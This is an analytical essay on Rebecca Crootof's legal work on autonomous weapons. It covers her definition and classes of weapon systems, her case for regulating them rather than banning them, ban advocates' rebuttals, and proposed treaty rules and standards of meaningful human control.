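# Rebecca Crootof's case for regulating autonomous weapons instead of banning them

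## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and which ones already exist

Autonomous weapons are, loosely, weapons that can find and attack a target without a person choosing that target. Campaigners began calling for a treaty against them in 2012. Article 36, a British group, dates its call to March of that year in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*. In November, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that governments should ban "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone deployed them. Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots* summarized the argument that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help limit the killing of civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they caused.

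The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, launched in London on April 23, 2013. In *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), it joined the demand for a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. The natural forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with added protocols on particular weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. That November its 117 parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts (Human Rights Watch, *Shaking the Foundations*). Eighty-seven countries took part in Geneva in May 2014 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Nations confront killer robots challenge*). They had no agreed definition of what they were discussing, and France and the United States thought it premature to write one, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

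Rebecca Crootof defined autonomous weapons in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), written when she was a doctoral candidate in law at Yale. She is now a professor of law, and in 2024 she was the first visiting scholar on the ethical, legal and societal implications of technology at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the University of Richmond School of Law's profile, *Rebecca Crootof*. Her article argued that armed forces already had autonomous weapons. Ban advocates, who want a treaty prohibiting the weapons, and ban skeptics, who think such a ban mistaken or unworkable, mostly agreed that they did not yet exist.

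### The rules that apply to attacks and to weapons

The law of armed conflict is the set of international rules on how wars may be fought, and two of its rules recur throughout the debate. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking direct part in hostilities and military objectives. They may not target soldiers who have surrendered or lie wounded. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. To apply this rule, judges ask what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time.

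Both rules govern attacks. A separate set governs the weapons themselves, and a weapon that violates any of them is inherently unlawful, meaning that every use of it is illegal. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, lists the ways this can happen. The weapon may cause needless suffering. Soldiers may be unable to direct it at a military objective or control its effects. Its makers may intend or expect it to do widespread and severe damage to the environment, though she regards this ground as less established than the others. A treaty may also ban it specifically, as one bans lasers designed to blind permanently. A rifle is not inherently unlawful, though a soldier can still use it to commit a crime. Similarly, if a ban advocate shows that a robot would mistake a farmer for a fighter in a crowded village, that makes it unlawful to use the robot there. To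 show that the robot is inherently unlawful, the advocate must also show that it has no lawful use.

### Crootof's definition, clause by clause

Crootof argues that a definition of autonomous weapons must suit the treaty that will contain it. A weapons treaty needs a definition based on whether a person must act before the machine uses lethal force against a specific target, whereas engineers measure autonomy on several scales at once and philosophers associate it with moral independence. She therefore defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon system that "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints".

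A "weapon system" includes the weapon and the equipment, software and personnel that make it work. It need not be lethal or have a physical form. Crootof considers Stuxnet, the computer worm widely credited with wrecking about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, a weapon system made of code.

The clause about conclusions in Crootof's definition separates autonomous weapons from automated ones. A traditional landmine is automated because it explodes when someone tugs the tripwire. Crootof imagines a second mine with autonomous capabilities, which detects the same tug and then runs calculations, perhaps to estimate whether a child or a tank caused it, before it explodes or stays inert. The programmed constraints can range from the limits of one mission to the law of armed conflict.

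Crootof defines autonomous weapons by what they are "capable of" doing, so a system that could attack without approval counts as autonomous even if its owners never let it do so.

The last clause turns on how precisely a person has chosen the target, and she explains it with a household robot. A Roomba vacuum cleaner has a SPOT mode, in which the owner picks a dirty patch and the machine spirals over it, and a CLEAN mode, in which the machine works out the size of the room and covers it. In SPOT mode the owner has selected the "target". In CLEAN mode the owner has only named the battlefield. A Roomba that never leaves SPOT mode is still an autonomous robot, because the other mode is there. The result is a scheme of four classes:

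| Class | How the weapon works | Crootof's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | A person must operate it at that moment | Rock, sword, pistol |
| Automated | It reacts to a preset trigger | Traditional landmine, tripwire sentry gun |
| Semi-autonomous | It can help to select or engage a target, but a person must act before it can do both | Remotely operated drone, guided munition aimed at a chosen target |
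| Autonomous | It can select and engage targets from information it has processed | Phalanx, Iron Dome, missiles that pick targets by general characteristics |

### The definitions she rejects

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who advocates a ban, would count as an autonomous weapon any automated system that can start lethal force without a person's "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision". Crootof shares his concern for human control but thinks this definition is too broad, since it covers both the crudest landmine and the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

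Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, used an extremely narrow definition. In a 2011 doctrine note, it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems with "the same level of situational understanding as a human" and classed everything below that as automated, however complex its rules. A missile could search for, choose and strike its own targets without counting as autonomous, so Britain's stated policy against using autonomous weapons ruled out almost nothing.

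Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who also advocates a ban, distinguished automatic robots, which run through a program in a structured environment, from autonomous ones, which operate in an open environment. By that test, a sentry gun would go from automatic to autonomous when soldiers moved it from a fenced corridor to a street. Crootof asks what would count as a structured environment in war, and adds that nobody could enforce a ban on a weapon whose legal category depends on where it is.

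Crootof's definition is closest to the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's 2012 directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. Like the directive, her definition starts from a person's decision to activate the weapon, places autonomy in choosing and attacking targets rather than in tasks such as piloting, and depends on what the weapon can do. She objects to the directive's separate category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are supposed to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive includes in that category homing munitions that find their target after launch, provided that operators follow procedures meant to ensure that only the intended targets come within the seeker's view. The physicist Mark Gubrud, whom she quotes, called this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through". The boundary between the two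 categories blurs because programmers will also set limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack.

### Weapons already in service

The Phalanx is a gun that navies mount on ships as a last defense against missiles and low-flying aircraft. Its software tracks an incoming object and checks whether it is approaching, could maneuver to hit the ship and is moving within a set range of speeds. If the object meets all three criteria, the gun fires unless the crew overrides it. Ships can run the Phalanx under the Aegis combat system, which has four modes. In the "semiautomatic" mode, an operator controls the use of lethal force. In the "casualty" mode, which is meant for when the operators are incapacitated, the system fires without them. Because that mode exists, Crootof classes the system as autonomous even when sailors approve every shot. She counted 23 navies allied with the United States that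 used some version of it.

Israel's Harpy is a clearer case. It loiters in the air, searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys those it finds. The person who launches it knows what kind of signal it will attack but not which radars it will hit. No one approves individual strikes, and the weapon is made for offense. Israel has sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

The evidence is weaker for the SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot that South Korea has reportedly installed along the demilitarized zone. It detects people, calls on them to surrender and fires after consulting a human supervisor. According to published reports, it also has a mode that needs no supervisor, and Crootof's classification depends on that mode. In her 2018 article she wrote only that the gun "allegedly" has this mode, and noted that South Korea says it always uses the gun with an operator.

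Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, is the hardest system to classify. It identifies an incoming rocket and recommends a response, and an operator has a few seconds to authorize the launch. Crootof's chart lists it as autonomous. In her view, an operator who has only seconds to act and has learned to trust the computer is mostly approving the system's choice, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible for a decision the system had effectively made. She therefore counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if the operator has enough time to judge what the target is, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. She grants that treating any human approval as enough, which would make Iron Dome semi-autonomous, has the benefit of clarity. That reading might also push armies toward designs that require a person's approval.

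The condition is sensible, but it makes her definition less neat. Crootof accepts that "sufficient time" will vary with the situation, so the same interceptor might be autonomous against a fast rocket and semi-autonomous against a slow drone, which is close to the fault she found in Sharkey.

### How well the definition holds up

Crootof concedes that critics have "some justification" for calling the line between automated and autonomous weapons arbitrary. A mine that measures the weight on its trigger does very little more than one that doesn't, and both act without human involvement. She considered dropping the clause in her definition that draws this line, but kept it because even minimal analysis seemed to her a relevant difference. This is a weak defense of the exact boundary, though few of the disputed weapons are close to it.

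The definition's reliance on capability matters more, because it puts a supervised gun that shoots down missiles in the same class as a machine that would hunt people through a city. Crootof answers that supervision, defensive use and the choice between human and material targets all concern how people use a weapon, and that rules can treat those uses differently. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, had proposed a separate class for human-supervised systems. She objected that their definition doesn't require anyone to supervise. Her argument is stronger if the aim is to decide which machines a treaty should cover at all, since a crew can change a weapon's mode with a switch. But her class is far too wide for a ban, and few ban advocates would want to prohibit everything in it.

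Ban advocates reply that they never meant these weapons. *Losing Humanity*, following Sharkey, labels existing defensive systems "automatic". Human Rights Watch's later report maintains that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", describes them as robots that would fire "without meaningful human intervention", and points out that the Korean sentry needs a human order to shoot. The two sides agree on most of what a Phalanx does, so much of their dispute over whether killer robots are "here" is about words. Harpy is harder for ban advocates to exclude, because no person chooses its target after someone launches it, and the campaign's launch statement described weapons that "select and attack targets", without limiting these to human targets. The definition also matters legally, because Crootof infers from the accepted use of such systems that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful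 as a class.

### Weapon, soldier, child or animal

Even an agreed definition would leave open which rules apply. Lawyers usually handle a new technology by comparing it to something the law already covers, and Crootof tests four such comparisons in her 2018 article. The choice of comparison can determine whether a robot is lawful. Under the rule of distinction, a weapon is acceptable if soldiers can use it discriminately, but a combatant has to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, which she thought no machine could then do. She observes that both sides of the ban debate switch between the two comparisons. Ban advocates treat the robot as a soldier when they argue that it will break the law, but as a weapon when they argue that states can ban it like any other. Ban skeptics call it a weapon that troops can aim lawfully, but also praise it as a soldier who never tires or takes revenge.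 Crootof admits that she also switched between the comparisons in 2015.

Comparing autonomous weapons to other weapons works for most systems now in service, but it fails when a system's independence matters. States must review new weapons for legality before fielding them, and a review assumes that the fielded weapon is the same as the approved one, which is not true of software that learns in the field. Testing is also difficult, because a mobile ground system may encounter surroundings that its testers never tried. Criminal law offers little help after an accident, because a war crime requires intent or recklessness. If a system unexpectedly destroys a hospital, the person who deployed it in good faith has not committed a war crime.

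If the law treats an autonomous weapon as a soldier, it must rely on training and punishment to control it. Military training assumes that recruits have common sense and an ordinary moral upbringing, and no one has settled what would count as training for code. Punishment cannot deter a machine. Holding the commander liable doesn't solve the problem either. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that they had reason to know of and failed to prevent or punish, but here the commander can neither foresee what the weapon will do nor punish it.

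The law on child soldiers doesn't transfer well to autonomous weapons. Child soldiers do seem a closer analogy, since they too act unpredictably and may be unable to form criminal intent. But the law bans their use mainly to protect the children, and a robot needs no such protection. The ban also makes a commander who recruits children a criminal from the start, so someone is always answerable, while no equivalent rule exists for autonomous weapons.

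Crootof thinks animals are in many ways the closest comparison to autonomous weapons. They act on their own, no one can teach them the law, and handlers manage the risk through training and limited use. In the Second World War, Soviet forces trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but they practiced on their own diesel-engined tanks, and on the battlefield the dogs sought out the familiar smell of diesel. An autonomous weapon could fail in the same way if its training did not match conditions in the field. The comparison is no use as a source of rules, however, because the law of armed conflict contains almost nothing about animals that fight.

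Comparing an autonomous system to a weapon understates its independence, while the other three comparisons overstate it, since an operator can switch the system to a supervised mode, a programmer can reprogram it and an enemy can hack it. All four also imply a single physical object, but the system may be malware or a network of sensors and drones in which no single component would concern a legal reviewer.

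Crootof concludes that states need additional law: standards for reviewing and training these systems, a way to assign responsibility for their accidents, and some agreement on how much human oversight any attack requires. But the military lawyer Charles Dunlap argues that strict adherence to the existing law of war regulates any weapon better than a special regime for each new technology. Crootof accepts that weapons law already governs most uses of today's systems. Her case for new law is strongest for software that learns. States could forbid learning in the functions that select and attack targets, keep deployments short, or schedule new evaluations, and she expects any of these measures to require at least new national guidelines.

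## Her case against a ban, and the answers of ban advocates

If armed forces already have autonomous weapons, a ban would require them to give up equipment they own. Crootof builds her case against a ban on that fact, in five steps:

1. Armed forces already use autonomous weapon systems.
2. They use them lawfully, and hardly anyone objects.
3. The class is therefore not inherently unlawful.
4. States rarely give up a lawful weapon that does something no other weapon can do.
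5. A ban would therefore fail, unless its drafters defined the weapons so narrowly that it covered almost nothing.

The first three steps concern the law, and the last two are predictions about how states will behave. A ban advocate can accept the first three and still want a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because states have banned weapons that had lawful uses.

Crootof needs only one lawful use to reach the third step, since an inherently unlawful weapon has none. She counts the Korean sentry gun as lawfully used because a person approves its shots, but that doesn't show that the gun could lawfully fire by itself. Harpy and the Phalanx are better evidence, since both can attack without anyone's approval. The lack of criticism is also weaker evidence than she suggests, because by her own account nearly everyone thought autonomous weapons did not exist yet, so few people had reason to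 object to the autonomy of a Phalanx.

Crootof does have one telling example. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner. She writes that Aegis may have played a part, yet six countries still used it in 2015 and nobody called the system itself unlawful. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to *Losing Humanity*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt blames the crew, who believed the plane was descending to attack even though the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

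### Distinction, and the problem of the wounded

Ban advocates' main legal objection is that a machine cannot reliably tell a civilian from a fighter. Crootof agreed that none could in 2015, but gave two reasons why this did not make the whole class unlawful. Some weapons can attack only one kind of object. Harpy detects radars, so it never has to judge whether a person is a soldier. (Civilian airports have radars too, so a lawful attack still depends on how people program the weapon and where they launch it.)

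Her other reason is that a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets is still lawful to use where there are only lawful targets. She follows Schmitt, who gives the example of Iraq's inaccurate SCUD missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert, but it broke the law when it fired them toward cities. Crootof adds the Korean demilitarized zone, where she thinks soldiers can presume that anyone in certain areas is a combatant or taking part in hostilities. The sentry gun might therefore be lawful there even without supervision. This example is less convincing, because defectors also cross the zone.

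Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) dismisses such cases as narrow hypotheticals. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area, argued that armies could lawfully fire them at a target in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) points out that armies later used them in populated places, including Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Crootof objects that the dismissal is a policy answer to a legal argument, and that weapons already in service are not hypothetical. She is right about the law, but ban advocates are predicting how armies will behave, and Schmitt's own example supports their prediction, since Iraq fired its SCUDs at cities.

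Crootof then offers ban advocates a better argument than the one they had stressed. A machine might not be able to tell an active fighter from a wounded one, whom the law protects. Commanders can find a battlefield without civilians, but wounded soldiers are likely wherever there is fighting. She limits the point to weapons that target people, because a Phalanx shoots only at missiles and aircraft. She sets aside the related worry that machines would give enemies no chance to surrender, because the law of armed conflict does not require attackers to offer one.

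### Proportionality, and the problem of long missions

Crootof accepts that no machine could weigh military advantage against civilian harm, but she replies that the commander can do the weighing beforehand, in one of two ways. The commander can judge a specific attack and let the system carry it out in a supervised mode, or judge all the attacks the weapon might make within a limited area and a short time and let it choose among them. She thinks armies use Harpy in the second way, and possibly Britain's Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that compares what its radar finds with a stored target signature. The commander must know what the weapon can do and consider what might change between launch and strike.

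Human Rights Watch answers that deciding to deploy a weapon is different from deciding to attack. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on conditions at the time of the attack, and a commander who has already launched the weapon relies on a programmer's forecast of how it will react to those conditions. This problem is serious for a weapon that flies for hours but slight for a missile that strikes within a minute, since any commander who fires a missile accepts that someone may walk into the target area.

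The dispute is therefore about how long a weapon operates and where, and Crootof agrees with her opponents about long missions. She writes that no commander could reasonably take responsibility for the judgment if much time passes before an attack or the weapon enters unknown territory. She concluded that nobody could lawfully deploy an autonomous weapon in that way in 2015. No system could yet carry out such missions, but developers were working on ones that could. One project, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, was meant to refuel itself by foraging for plants.

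These two concessions support a narrower ban, on machines that pick out people as targets and on long autonomous missions in unfamiliar places. Crootof treats such limits as regulation, but a rule that forbids a kind of weapon is a ban on that kind. The concession about the wounded is the stronger basis for a ban. An artillery crew that shells a trench may hit wounded soldiers it cannot see, but a machine that aims at individuals needs some way to recognize those who can no longer fight. Better machines might overcome both problems, so the concessions cannot justify a permanent ban without a moral argument as well.

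### The Martens Clause and the delegation of killing

Under the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Some lawyers read the clause narrowly, as guidance where the law has a gap, while others read it broadly, as making humanity and public conscience separate tests that any new weapon must pass.

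Human Rights Watch prefers the broad reading. It argues that robots fail the test of humanity because they cannot feel compassion, and that they offend the public conscience. Its main evidence about the public conscience is a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 68 percent of respondents with an opinion opposed the move toward fully autonomous weapons.

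Crootof objects to the wording of Carpenter's survey, which asked about "completely autonomous" weapons that make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". She thinks respondents could have imagined machines under no restraint. Nobody knows how many would oppose weapons that operate within programmed limits. The criticism is fair, but it is only a guess that different wording would have changed many answers. Later polls also found majorities against the weapons, with 56 percent opposed in a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, which Human Rights Watch cites, and 61 percent in an Ipsos poll across 26 countries, published in 2019. Majorities of that size might persuade a government to negotiate, but they are weak evidence that the weapons are already illegal.

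Crootof also doubts that the clause applies, because the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons. This goes too far, since that law governs every weapon and the clause would then almost never matter. She argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that lawyers usually cite the clause to support other legal arguments and that it is not strong enough to justify a ban alone.

Asaro claims that the law already forbids delegating the decision to kill to an automated process. Crootof replies that no treaty contains such a rule, and that states' behavior suggests the opposite, since they have long used automated weapons that kill without a "considered and informed decision." She regards his claim as a moral one, or at best a proposal for new law. Her reply rebuts his description of existing law but leaves open whether states should adopt the rule. She also rejects the accountability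 objection on legal grounds, since a weapon's legality has never depended on whether someone can be punished for its misuse. She acknowledges that ban advocates' strongest arguments are moral, political and strategic.

### Eight traits of successful bans

Crootof uses the history of weapons bans to support her prediction that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail. She counts a ban as successful if states agree to it and it limits the use of the weapon. She examines nine past attempts and identifies eight traits that seem to help a ban succeed.

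| Trait that helps a ban | Past case | Her score for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon causes needless suffering | Explosive bullets (1868) | Neutral: a robot's bullet wounds like a soldier's |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Biological weapons | Neutral: armies can direct existing systems at lawful targets |
| It is ineffective | Expanding bullets | Against: it can react faster than any person |
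| Other means achieve the same end | Blinding lasers | Against: many of its tasks have no substitute |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Chemical weapons, with a treaty annex on specific agents | Against: states don't yet know all the uses, and violations are hard to see |
| Earlier rules exist | Bans on poison, which preceded the chemical weapons treaty | Neutral: no directly relevant rules |
| The public and civil society want a ban | Landmines and cluster munitions | In favor |
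| Enough states commit themselves | Bombing from the air, where major powers declined to renew a ban in 1907 | Against: at most five states wanted a ban in May 2014, and Britain opposed one |

Most of the failed bans concerned weapons that were both highly effective and unique. Twenty-four states ratified the 1899 five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but after the Wright brothers flew, France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify its successor. Later treaties required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Submarines had no room for the crews, and in the Second World War every state with submarines except Japan broke the rule in some way. Crootof admits that a ban on a useful weapon can succeed, since chemical weapons had proved useful in many situations and the ban on them is among the most effective.

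Her list of traits is a reasonable summary of past cases but a weak basis for prediction, because she gives the traits no weights and one of them, commitment by states, is close to the result she wants to predict. One of her reasons for opposing a ban also counts against her own proposal. Outsiders cannot tell whether a sentry gun is in its supervised mode, so rules about when crews may use that mode would be as hard to verify as a ban.

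Crootof regards the treaty's definition of an autonomous weapon as perhaps the most critical factor. If the definition requires humanlike understanding, as Britain's did, states may sign, but the treaty will prohibit almost nothing. The researcher Nicolas Marsh noticed that such a definition is also odd, because a machine able to reason like a person could presumably make the ethical judgments whose absence inspired the campaign for a ban. If the definition sets a low threshold for autonomy, states will refuse to give up equipment they depend on. But a definition could fall between these extremes. A ban on machines that hunt people, for example, would allow missile defenses and still prohibit a weapon that armies might want.

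### What has happened to weapon bans since 2015

In 2015 Crootof cited nuclear weapons as an example of how decades of campaigning may not be enough to secure a ban, and wrote that one "still seems out of reach". Two years later, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. She underestimated what determined states could conclude without the great powers. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty is not yet a success by her standard. She had written that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out.

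The recent withdrawals from older treaties fit her view better, because governments that had renounced a useful weapon in safer times wanted it back when they expected to need it. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Convention that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five countries border Russia and cited the threat from it.

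Ban advocates can also cite the landmine treaty, which prohibited a weapon in widespread use. Crootof herself reports that production and use fell dramatically after it took effect, although China, Russia and the United States never joined. About 160 states remain in the treaty. So states can ban an effective weapon, and most will keep to the ban for decades, but the states that feel most threatened are the most likely to leave.

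### The dispute over blinding lasers

Ban advocates' favorite precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol banning permanently blinding lasers. States agreed to it before anyone had used such a weapon in combat, and Crootof calls it possibly "the most successful ban of all time", with no recorded violations.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, finds five parallels between blinding lasers and fully autonomous weapons. According to the memorandum, both offend against the Martens Clause, threaten civilians and could spread to irresponsible users. States also disagreed about what existing law required in each case, which a treaty would settle, and governments feared that a ban would restrict related technology they wanted to keep. The United States, which had invested in blinding lasers, accepted the 1995 protocol banning them on condition that it could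 keep lasers for targeting and range-finding.

In November 2015, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof combined her list of traits with one by the legal scholar Sean Watts, making twelve in all, and again found that only civil society engagement favored a ban on autonomous weapons. States knew exactly what they were giving up with blinding lasers, whose effects were limited and predictable. They also had a substitute, since lasers that dazzle people temporarily can often do the same job, and American forces later used them in Iraq. The protocol banning blinding lasers still allows lasers that kill, which she calls "morally bizarre". Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* also treats it as an anomaly that states may incinerate people with a laser but may not blind them. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are new, disruptive and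 hard to replace, and there is no agreement on which count as "fully" autonomous.

Human Rights Watch anticipated part of this argument in its memorandum. It concedes that blinding lasers are one type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, while fully autonomous weapons are a broad class that might, and it concludes that a ban is therefore all the more pressing. Crootof replies that Human Rights Watch never considers how these differences affect states' willingness to give up the weapons. She is right to object, because the greater military value that makes a ban more urgent also makes states less likely to accept one.

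Her post does not answer another part of the memorandum, which does address what states want. Experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1991 estimated that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The weapons would be cheap, and the Red Cross later said that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers. The same argument could apply to small autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers predicted in a 2015 open letter that these would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The argument applies less well to expensive naval defenses, which few armed groups could buy or operate.

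On balance, the laser protocol is a poor precedent for banning everything Crootof calls autonomous, but a better one for a narrow ban. In 1995 governments gave up one use of lasers after making sure they could keep the others, and they might give up machines that target people if they could keep their missile defenses.

### Clarity, stigma and moral grounds

Ban advocates also challenge some of Crootof's premises directly. Human Rights Watch denies the fourth step of her argument, that autonomous weapons are uniquely useful. Remotely operated weapons can also be precise and keep soldiers out of danger, and "automatic" systems can stop missiles, though Crootof would call many of those systems autonomous. Human Rights Watch offers no substitute for a weapon that keeps working after the enemy cuts its radio link, but argues that this ability is dangerous because nobody could then override a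 bad decision.

Human Rights Watch challenges Crootof's idea of success. It expects a ban to influence even states that never join, because other governments and the public would come to see the weapon as illegitimate. Crootof accepts that this can happen and credits the landmine treaty with increasing the stigma against mines. She answers that regulation can also stigmatize designs and uses that states have not approved. But a government is under less pressure when it may lawfully own a weapon than when owning it is illegal.

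Ban advocates also say that a ban would be clearer because any use would be a violation, whereas under regulation observers would have to examine each use and argue over questions such as what counts as a populated area. Crootof replies that autonomy will grow gradually, and that rules can deal with the gray areas better than a single line can. Both sides underrate how hard it is to draw their own lines. The advocates' line depends on "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition, and Crootof's rules would need many lines of the same kind. The advocates argue more convincingly that possession itself is dangerous, because an army that owns a weapon may misuse it in an emergency, and a dictator or armed group that acquires one can remove the limits in its software. A ban on production would reduce both risks, if states obeyed it.

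Human Rights Watch also objects on moral grounds. It argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it decide to kill offends human dignity however accurate it becomes. Armies already use autonomous weapons, but this does not refute the objection, since a practice can be lawful and still wrong. Ban advocates do need to explain, however, when using such weapons becomes wrong. Harpy selects radars as targets and may kill their crews. If that is acceptable, the objection must be to machines that select people, not to every machine whose choice of target leads to a death.

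The lawful use of autonomous weapons in war today, on which Crootof bases her argument, also proves little about policing. Human Rights Watch notes that human rights law allows the police to kill only as a last resort, when necessary to protect life and proportionate to the threat, and doubts that anyone could program a machine to judge this. Its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* also cites threats to privacy and peaceful assembly.

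Her fifth step is weaker now than in 2015 because ban advocates have changed what they ask for. In 2020, Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty that would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data but prohibit only some of them.

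## Treaty rules, human control and her influence on the UN talks

Crootof disagrees with many ban skeptics as well as with ban advocates. Schmitt and the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher thought the existing law of armed conflict could govern autonomous weapons, and the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expected that law to adapt as the machines developed. Crootof accepts that the law already applies, but objects to how international law develops when nobody deliberately shapes it. No world legislature weighs the ethics of a weapon before armies buy it, so new law grows out of what states have already done, and states act on their short-term interests. Without deliberate rules, she argues, the law comes to reflect how armies use a new weapon, and so to permit it.

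She adds that the law of armed conflict requires states to review new weapons but places few limits on research or on the spread of weapons. Greater autonomy puts more time and distance between a commander's decision to launch a weapon and the moment it kills. If armies grow used to such gaps, their practice could loosen the standard for complying with the rules of distinction and proportionality.

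Skeptics object that rules written for one technology soon become outdated. Crootof largely agrees, writing that specific provisions may quickly become obsolete, that the systems now in use cause little controversy, and that nobody fully understands what more autonomous ones will do. Broad principles would last longer, but states could twist them more easily, so she would pair them with a body that has authority to interpret the treaty. States that insist on a veto over a treaty's text are unlikely to give another body that authority. The objection is weaker for limits on where or for how long a weapon may operate, which should become outdated slowly because they do not depend on how the weapon works.

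### A framework treaty with later protocols

Crootof compares three kinds of treaty. A comprehensive one, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, would regulate everything from development to use, but she thinks states would never agree on it, because they do not yet understand autonomous weapons as well as they understood chemical ones. Separate treaties on single issues, like those on nuclear testing, are easier to conclude and amend, but they may conflict and each will have different members. She prefers a framework convention, which sets out definitions and guiding principles and leaves the hard questions to later protocols. She admits that the convention itself would have little force and arguably "just kicks the can further down the road".

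A new protocol to the CCW was the obvious first choice, because the CCW is a framework convention and already had momentum in 2015. If the CCW faltered or produced only minimal rules, Crootof suggested that willing states could negotiate a separate treaty, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions.

She offers sample rules for such a treaty to consider:

- **Renewed consent.** The weapon checks in with a human operator at regular intervals and shuts down or destroys itself if the operator does not renew approval.
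- **Limits on targets.** The weapon may attack only objects, or may perform only non-lethal tasks such as reconnaissance.
- **Limits on movement and place.** The weapon must be stationary, or may operate in outer space and the deep sea but not in cities.
- **Responsibility.** States answer for what their autonomous weapons do, and may have to follow set practices for training operators or supervising the weapons.

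The consent rule is the most inventive of these and would prevent the long, unsupervised missions that worry her most. But an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming its radio link, and militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they keep working when jammed. The limits on targets and places would require militaries to give up less, since a naval gun that fires at missiles already satisfies both.

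Crootof would supplement the treaty with informal guidance, which experts can revise faster than a treaty. Her models are the *Tallinn Manual*, in which experts set out how international law applies to cyberwarfare, and the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians count as taking part in hostilities. Neither binds any state, but both gave governments and scholars a text to debate. She would have engineers and manufacturers help write a similar manual on autonomous weapons.

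### What "meaningful human control" could require

In 2015 Crootof mentioned meaningful human control as a principle that a treaty might clarify. The phrase had spread quickly after Article 36 used it in a briefing paper for the 2014 meeting of experts, and hardly any government opposed it. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, attributes this support to the phrase's lack of a settled meaning. One state could require a person to approve every action of the weapon, which would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon. Another could accept a person who watches and can veto. A third could say that people exercise control when they write the software, which would rule out almost none. An American delegate seemed to suggest this last reading in 2014.

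A trained and informed person who approves each action is in control, while an untrained person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is a "human rubber stamp" and probably a scapegoat. Cyber defense falls between these clear cases because attacks arrive too fast for anyone to approve each response.

Several organizations tried to list what human control requires, including the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons.

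| Organization | Conditions for meaningful human control |
|---|---|
| Committee for Robot Arms Control | Full awareness of the target area; active thought and enough time to deliberate about the target and likely harm; a quick way to suspend or abort the attack |
| Center for a New American Security | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to ensure the attack is lawful; a tested weapon and trained operators |
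| Article 36 | Predictable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment and a chance to intervene; accountability |
| ICRC | Strict limits on the task, targets, surroundings, area and duration; room for oversight; the ability to deactivate the weapon |

Crootof finds these lists useful but thinks they shift the argument to the meaning of new words, such as "informed" and "sufficient". They also leave open whether a person must control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A commander who writes the rules of engagement, one who orders a strike and a soldier who carries it out all exercise some control, and the principle does not specify whose control matters.

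Crootof argues that the vagueness of "meaningful human control" is useful because it lets states agree on a principle before they agree on its details. States can agree that everyone has a right to life, for example, and argue afterwards about abortion and capital punishment. Weapons law already has two vague rules of this kind, one against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and one against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. She would add a third, against weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and state practice would gradually clarify what it means.

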